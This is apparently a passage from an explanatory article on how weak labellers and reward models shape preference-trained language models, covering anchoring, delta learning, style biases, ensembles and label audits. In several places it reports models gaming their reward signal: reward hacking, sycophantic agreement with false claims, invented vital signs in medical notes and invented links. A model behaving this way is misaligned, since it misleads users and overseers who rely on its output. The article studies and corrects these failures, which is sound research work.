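Differences between the datasets also make some failures hard to interpret. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's choices. A student that learned one dataset's standards perfectly would still not match another dataset's preferences.

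### Anchoring the student

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset replaces some of the student's general knowledge about good answers with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each token of an answer, it compares the student's hidden state (the list of numbers the model computes internally) with that of the frozen copy at the last layer. The loss becomes

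$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the weak labels} + \lambda \times \text{average squared difference in hidden states}$$

with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The student can still learn from the labels but pays a penalty for changing how it represents the answers. Larger penalties generally made the results worse, because they left the student too little room to learn.

Anchored students did better than those with ordinary training in about three-quarters of the 24 transfers, and the average gap fell from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from the part of the gap due to weak labels, which shrank from 1.15 to 0.23. The confidence method that had worked well on OpenAI's language tasks reduced the average gap only to 6.27.

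The researchers also tested selection directly by having Llama students pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers. The HelpSteer3 student picked the best answer 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers didn't train another model on the selected answers.

Anchoring failed most clearly for a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Its accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 59.4% for both its labeller and a student with ordinary training. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer didn't solve the problem. Even the larger model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels reached only 58.4%, less than the small labeller. Weak labels therefore can't be the whole cause, and using them better probably wouldn't fix the failure.

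In these experiments, each labeller labelled data from the same dataset it had trained on, but a reward model often has to label answers unlike those it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with image classifiers. The labeller trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs altered in 19 ways, for example by adding noise or blur. For 11 of the 19 alterations, the student ended up less accurate than the labeller. *Trust Functions* (2026) also warns that confident but wrong weak labels can do great damage when the data changes.

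Jeon and colleagues had some success using several labellers instead of one. Their method trains the student first on examples where all the labellers agree, then adjusts each labeller's weight as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeller, without using any correct labels. The method also improved results on preference data, but it relies on labellers that make different mistakes. If every labeller overrates long answers, changing the weights won't remove the bias.

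### Confident mistakes where the labeller is unsure

Disagreeing with the labeller can make a student better or worse. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, analyse this using squared differences between scores. Write $r^*$ for an answer's true reward, $r_w$ for the labeller's score and $r_s$ for the student's. Averaging over answers gives

$$E[(r^*-r_s)^2] = E[(r^*-r_w)^2] - E[(r_s-r_w)^2] - 2E[(r^*-r_s)(r_s-r_w)]$$

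The left side is the student's error. The right side combines the labeller's error, the disagreement between the two models, and a term that depends on whether the student moves toward the truth when it disagrees with the labeller.

Suppose the labeller scores every answer 0.2 too high, a squared error of 0.04, and the student's scores differ from the labeller's by 0.1. The student's squared error is 0.01 if its scores are closer to the truth and 0.09 if they are further away. The size of the disagreement is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the student is more accurate than the labeller.

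Osooli and colleagues derive an upper limit on the student's error:

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{labeller's error}} + \sqrt{\text{disagreement}}\right)^2$$

In the example, this is (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. The limit describes the worst case and is never below the labeller's own error, so it can't show that a student has improved on the labeller.

They then split both quantities into bias (the difference between average scores), variance (how widely each model's scores spread) and covariance (how far the scores rise and fall together). For example, the disagreement is the squared bias plus both models' variances, minus twice their covariance. High covariance reduces disagreement, but it can also mean the student has copied the labeller's mistakes.

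The researchers trained Llama models in four ways on each of two preference datasets to see which of these quantities are associated with dangerous mistakes. They measured "blind-spot deception", the share of a student's errors in which the student gave the correct choice a probability below 25% while the labeller was unsure, giving it between 25% and 75%. Despite its name, the measure doesn't show intent to deceive.

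In seven of the eight settings, the share ranged from 0.2% to 16.2%. In the eighth, where both labeller and student were trained with reinforcement learning, it was 45.7%. The student's variance was most strongly associated with these errors, with a rank correlation of 0.929 (1 means the two always rise together). Leaving out the eighth setting lowered the correlation only to 0.893.

Osooli and colleagues call this result exploratory because it comes from only eight settings. Some of the correlation is also built into the measure, because a student whose probabilities all stay near 50% can't make a confident mistake. The lowest variance, about 0.014, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12, so few of that student's probabilities would fall below 25%. The highest variance, 0.088, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30. Variance may still be a useful warning sign, but the researchers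 didn't test whether reducing it prevents the errors.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

A student can also learn from answers that are worse than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that preference training needs only a reliable difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can work even when imitating the chosen answers would make the student worse.

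In a first test, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback the answers of models that roughly matched or beat a small Llama model, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

A further experiment replaced the scorer entirely. Tülu 3's developers had used GPT-4o to score answers from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. The replacement always chose the answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters over the answer from one with 1.5 billion, without checking which was better. This rule matched GPT-4o's verdicts 80.5% of the time.

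| Training data for Tülu-3-8B | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5 itself. Correcting the size-based labels with GPT-4o changed about a fifth of them but didn't improve the average.

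*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses a proof about a simple classifier to explain when this can work. The proof treats each model as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a model's accuracy depends on how closely its direction lines up with the correct one. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Because the better teacher is closer to the correct direction, the difference between the teachers points partly in that direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm only if it lines up with the errors the student already has.

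Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarity to the correct direction (1 for a perfect match) of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The main condition for improvement is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures the overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors. Take teachers at 0.6 and 0.4 and a student at 0.8, better than both. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so the student improves if $s$ is below 0.09. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, this allows a cosine of up to about 0.12 between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so unrelated errors would rarely cause trouble.

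But the errors of real language models aren't random directions. If the better teacher uses more lists than the worse one and the student already uses too many, the overlap could be large.

In the same work, a Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three and the rejected answer two. Imitating the chosen answers reduced its average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. A student can therefore exceed its training examples in bad habits, not just in quality.

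A quality gap between the paired answers doesn't guarantee improvement either. When the researchers paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, the student got worse. They suspect that training had made both answers less likely, which is harmful when both are much better than what the student writes.

### What a fixed pair of models builds into the labels

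Labelling by size avoids a scorer's biases but introduces others. If the same model writes every chosen answer, each of its habits becomes a clue to which answer is preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how useful such a clue is. If the larger model has a habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$, the habit alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

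$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a student that uses only the presence of a list to choose between answers will be right 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Overall averages can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, both models use headings in half their answers. But a student can tell maths from code, so it can identify the chosen answer 80% of the time from headings alone.

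Curci and colleagues tested this on prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model, using several pairs of models to write new answers. When Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters wrote the answers, the chosen one was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo pairs had almost no length bias, but their chosen and rejected answers still differed in style. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and heading marks had an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo pair and 100% for another pair of models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 50%.

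Students trained on single-pair data learned to tell chosen from rejected answers more easily, by about 27 percentage points, but this didn't make them better at the benchmarks. OLMo2-1B's average benchmark score rose 4.80 points with the original data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and fell 0.14 points with single-pair data.

This conflicts with the earlier results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 improved from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on data from a single Qwen pair, and to 54.8 with its original preference data. Student size probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues also got worse results from single-pair data with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two studies used different pairs of models and different benchmarks, and no experiment has isolated which difference matters.

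They also haven't shown directly that style caused the poor results, which would require changing the style of the answers while keeping everything else the same. Instead, they drew answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, so that no single model's habits always marked the better answer. Compared with the average single pair, this improved results for three of four students. For Gemma2-2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The students still did much worse than with the judged data, so using a variety of models closed only part of the gap.

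A reward model could create the same problem if it chose between answers from a few models and nearly always preferred the same one.

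## Testing and correcting the labels before training

Labels are easiest to fix before a student trains on them. A developer can correct the reward model, change how its scores select answers, or inspect the finished labels. Each method leaves some errors, so the developer still needs to test the student after training.

### Retraining the reward model on rewritten answers

If a reward model overrates vague or padded answers, a developer can train it further on pairs in which such an answer is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with a method called counterfactual data augmentation. To reduce a bias towards jargon, for example, they took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer contained much jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from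 Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 (from 39.4% to 32.5%) |

The training made results worse for two of the five features, flattery and lists. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and lists about as often, so training against these features overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure each bias first and add pairs only for features that the reward model overrates. The training barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call this a coarse measure of how useful the models are in practice.

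This method works only for biases that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to look for others. A reward model scores 50 pairs of answers, and a second model proposes reasons for each verdict. A reason counts as a possible bias only if people preferred the other answer and editing the answers shows that the feature it names affects the score. But a bias that affects one pair in 100 would be absent from about 60% of 50-pair samples.

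### Giving format its own score

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $q$ and a format score $f$. The two are added together to predict which answer people chose, and an extra term in the loss pushes them apart:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big[(q+f)_{\text{chosen}}-(q+f)_{\text{rejected}}\big] + \lambda\big[\,|\rho(q,n)|-\rho(f,n)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and $\rho$ is a correlation across a batch of answers. The extra term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with $n$ and the format score has a strong positive correlation with $n$. After training, the developer uses only the quality score.

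Bold text was hard to correct for because fewer than 2% of answers had any, so many batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs with bold text together and skipped the extra term for batches without any. Before this change, correcting for bold text lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%.

| Reward model | Picked the bold version | Picked the list version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
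|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but those pairs made up 57% of the data, and losing them made the reward model less accurate on all four parts of the test. The two-score model kept its accuracy. However, the researchers had removed test pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the test can't show whether the quality score now undervalues lists that help the reader.

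Some methods avoid retraining the whole reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the weights in the last layer, which turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Shinoda and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct each score for five style features as the model produces it.

### Adjusting scores for length

The simplest correction at the selection stage is to subtract a penalty from each score:

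$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

Suppose answer A in the Moon example has 1,200 characters and answer B has 400. With $\alpha = 0.001$, A's score drops from 1.8 to 0.6 and B's from 1.1 to 0.7, so B, the correct answer, now scores higher than A, which contains the mistake. This happens because B is shorter, so if B had contained the mistake instead, the wrong answer would have scored higher.

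Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, scored answers using the ratio between the probabilities of a student already trained with DPO and those of the reference model. They tried random values of the length penalty $\alpha$ and kept the one that brought the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers closest together. Without a penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. With $\alpha = 0.023$, they were 21 characters shorter. Training the student on the new pairs, mixed with older preference data, raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 8 points.

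Labels with an average length gap of zero can still favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others. Zero is also a questionable target, because people often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. A gentler option is to estimate how scores rise with length and remove only that trend. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) tested corrections of this kind on 33 reward models and improved the accuracy of nearly all of them on RewardBench. None of these adjustments addresses sycophancy or factual mistakes.

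### Averaging several reward models

Using several reward models together, as an ensemble, can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

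The researchers then used the reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons to judge the selected summaries. A summary selected with a single reward model beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the median score, or subtracting a penalty for differences between the models' scores, gave similar results to averaging.

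Averaging can't remove an error that every member makes. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the shared error and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of each model's individual error, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{k}$$

If half of the error variance in the earlier calculation, with 16 answers and equal amounts of quality and error, comes from a preference for length that all the models share, averaging five models raises the quality gain from 1.25 to 1.40. No number of extra models could raise it above 1.45. The kept answers also get longer, from 0.88 standard deviations above average to 0.99, because averaging reduces the models' individual noise and so gives the shared bias more influence on which answer is kept.

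*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with enough members, an ensemble with a shared bias trains the same student as a single scorer with that bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw shared errors when they used ensembles for reinforcement learning. In a chatbot experiment, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data had a certain list format. After training, about half of the student's answers had it, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. In the summary experiment, the student trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before. The researchers suggest that reward models disagree usefully about answers similar to their training data but can all make the same mistake about unfamiliar ones.

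An ensemble therefore needs reward models that differ in both their base models and their training comparisons. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma, for example, inherit different values but could share a length bias if they were trained on the same comparisons.

Two scorers that measure different things can also check each other. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge maths solutions with correct final answers, and it judged 26% to contain faulty reasoning. They scored each step with a separate model and dropped the lowest-scoring half of the solutions. This removed 66% of the faulty ones, only somewhat more than the 50% expected from dropping half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still faulty.

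### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If reward models are least reliable on unusual answers, a developer can lower the scores of those answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this pessimism. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so the size of its error shows how unfamiliar the answer is. Selection then uses

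$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

In the test, a small Llama model wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each problem. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
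| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder problems, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results, probably more because the reward model was so bad there than because of the penalty.

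Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also lacked the final line the instructions required, so it would look unfamiliar whether or not it was correct.

Pessimism penalizes unfamiliar answers, so it misses any error that appears in typical ones. If the student already writes long, bulleted answers, those get little penalty, while an unusually good answer may get a large one. Yu and colleagues only selected answers and did not train a student on them, so the effect on students is unknown.

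### Choosing which answers people should check

A few human ratings can help to correct a scorer, but a random sample is unlikely to contain its rarest mistakes. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling, which looks for answers that a student might learn to write because of an error in the scorer. Let $\pi_f$ be the student that training on a score $f$ would produce. The chance of sending an answer $x$ to a reviewer is proportional to

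$$\max_f \pi_f(x)$$

where $f$ ranges over all scores reasonably close to the current scorer's. An answer is therefore more likely to be reviewed if some plausible version of the score would make it common. In practice, the developer trains a trial student on the current scores, samples its answers and throws out some of the most probable ones so that rarer answers get more weight.

The researchers tried this on a model that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored each note for completeness, so it rewarded notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra rated eight notes in place of an expert, and another model used those ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

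| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, according to the stand-in expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

At a rate of 1.6%, a random sample of eight notes has only a 12% chance of including any of these cases, so the rewritten instructions would usually not mention them.

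A second test used trivia questions in which the user believes a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge raised this to 37.7%. With 256 corrected labels on ordinary answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but the same number of envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. The researchers calculated these rates from the model's probabilities instead of training it.

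Envelope sampling requires an extra training run, and its theory assumes the scorer is already fairly close to the truth. The method also can't correct mistakes the reviewers share. A developer who only selects answers could get some of the benefit with fewer resources by sampling far more answers than usual and having people rate the highest-scoring ones.

### Dropping pairs with close scores

When two answers have nearly the same score, the label is close to a guess, so many developers drop such pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairs with small score gaps trained students poorly, but that the widest gap was not the best either. With 200 answers per prompt, the best results usually came from pairing an answer about two standard deviations above the average score with one about two below. For one Llama model, this improved the length-adjusted win rate by about 3 points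 over pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite. It keeps pairs with small gaps, on the theory that a student learns most from difficult examples, and reports better results than with large-gap pairs. It calculates the gaps from a DPO-trained model's probabilities instead of a separate reward model's scores, which may explain some of the conflict.

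Dropping pairs with close scores removes random errors much better than systematic ones. Suppose again that the score is quality plus half of an unrelated length feature. Among random pairs, the labels favor the better answer 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. If a developer drops the half of the pairs with the smallest score gaps, these figures rise to 98% and 73%, so the labels become more accurate but also favor length more consistently.

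### Comparing selected answers with the rest

A developer can test the labels by comparing the selected answers with the unselected ones for the same prompts. Useful measures include length, bold text, lists, how often an answer accepts a user's false claim, and words that are much more common in the selected answers. If the prompts were different, a difference between the answers could come from the subject. For example, selected answers might contain more code because the reward model gives higher scores to coding prompts.

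Comparing the chosen and rejected answers before training can predict much of how the student will change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, before using it to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Differences between chosen and rejected answers across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed during training. For differences that appeared only with certain kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%.

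The comparison revealed examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer such requests. It also revealed flattering replies to speculative physics and links to support resources. When the trained model wrote such links, most were invented. These patterns often involved only about 0.1% of the data, so a simple average would have hidden them.

A developer can also search for patterns automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the RewardBench 2 test set for surface features that predict the label. It found the familiar differences in length and formatting, and in the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. This could mean there is no shortcut, or that the candidate features could not describe it.

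Finding a pattern doesn't mean a developer can remove it. Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering the data and subtracting a feature's strength from the training reward. Both methods reduced bold text, emojis and other formatting, but correcting one habit usually changed the others too. For four narrower behaviours, including the physics flattery and the invented links, the best correction helped on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. This kind of comparison would also miss a preference that leaves no visible trace, though methods for recovering hidden traits might find it.

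### An invented audit

The following example shows how these checks fit together. All its numbers are invented.

A developer samples eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring answer to each for supervised fine-tuning. In 1,000 of the prompts, the user makes a claim that the developer knows is false.

| Measure | Selected answers | Unselected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 262 words | 214 words |
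| Contains a list | 58% | 41% |
| Accepts the false claim | 31% | 22% |
| Contains the word "tapestry" | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The reward model favours all four features, but the counts don't show whether people would agree. The developer therefore picks 300 of the selected answers at random and has people compare each with an unselected answer to the same prompt, without telling them which is which. They prefer the selected answer 62% of the time, so the scores contain useful information.

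The developer then splits these 300 pairs by whether the selected answer is much longer than the other one. In the 150 pairs where it is, people prefer the selected answer 81 times, or 54%, which is hardly better than chance. In the other 150 pairs, they prefer it 105 times, or 70%. The reward model is therefore probably favoring extra length that people don't want.

People also review the 300 selected answers with the highest scores. They prefer these only 51% of the time, which suggests that the reward model is least reliable on the answers it scores highest. A random sample alone would have missed this. The developer could respond by sampling fewer candidates.

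The developer adds a length penalty, which shortens the selected answers to 216 words. The share with lists falls to 46% and the share with "tapestry" to 0.9%, since both were more common in long answers. The penalty barely changes how often the answers accept false claims, which is now 30%, so for those 1,000 prompts the developer selects only from answers that correct the user.

The developer then trains one student on the original labels, one on the corrected labels, and a third, as a control, on randomly selected answers. The control helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of training. People compare each student with the starting model on 500 new prompts, and the developer checks for false claims on another 1,000.

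| Model | Average length | Accepts false claims | People prefer it to the starting model | Score from the labelling reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 220 words | 23% | – | 0.50 |
| Random selection | 218 words | 24% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Original labels | 255 words | 29% | 57% | 1.10 |
| Corrected labels | 224 words | 20% | 60% | 0.85 |

The corrected labels clearly beat random selection. With 500 prompts, the difference between 57% and 60% is too small to show that people prefer the student trained on the corrected labels to the one trained on the original labels. The student trained on the corrected labels does accept far fewer false claims and write shorter answers.

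The audit takes 2,100 human comparisons. Having people choose the best of eight answers to every prompt would have taken 140,000.

### Testing the student with a different scorer

In this example, the student trained on the original labels gets the highest score from the reward model that produced them, because that student has learned what the reward model overrates. The same would happen with any bias. The reward model outputs only a total, so a point gained from extra length looks the same as a point gained from quality.

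A different reward model helps only if it makes different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the language models they had trained with reinforcement learning using both a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models used in training, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluations revealed more reward hacking, with some of the trained models getting worse as they moved further from the starting model. The researchers also found that reward models tended to overrate answers selected by a reward model with the same pretraining.

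A scorer used for testing should have a different base model and different preference data from the scorer that made the labels. Even then, it may share common biases, such as GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for bold text. People are a better check, though they have their own biases and may miss a factual error in a fluent answer. Counts of words, lists and accepted false claims don't depend on anybody's preferences, so a developer can use them to see where a student's higher win rate may have come from. The developer should repeat these tests after any later reinforcement learning.
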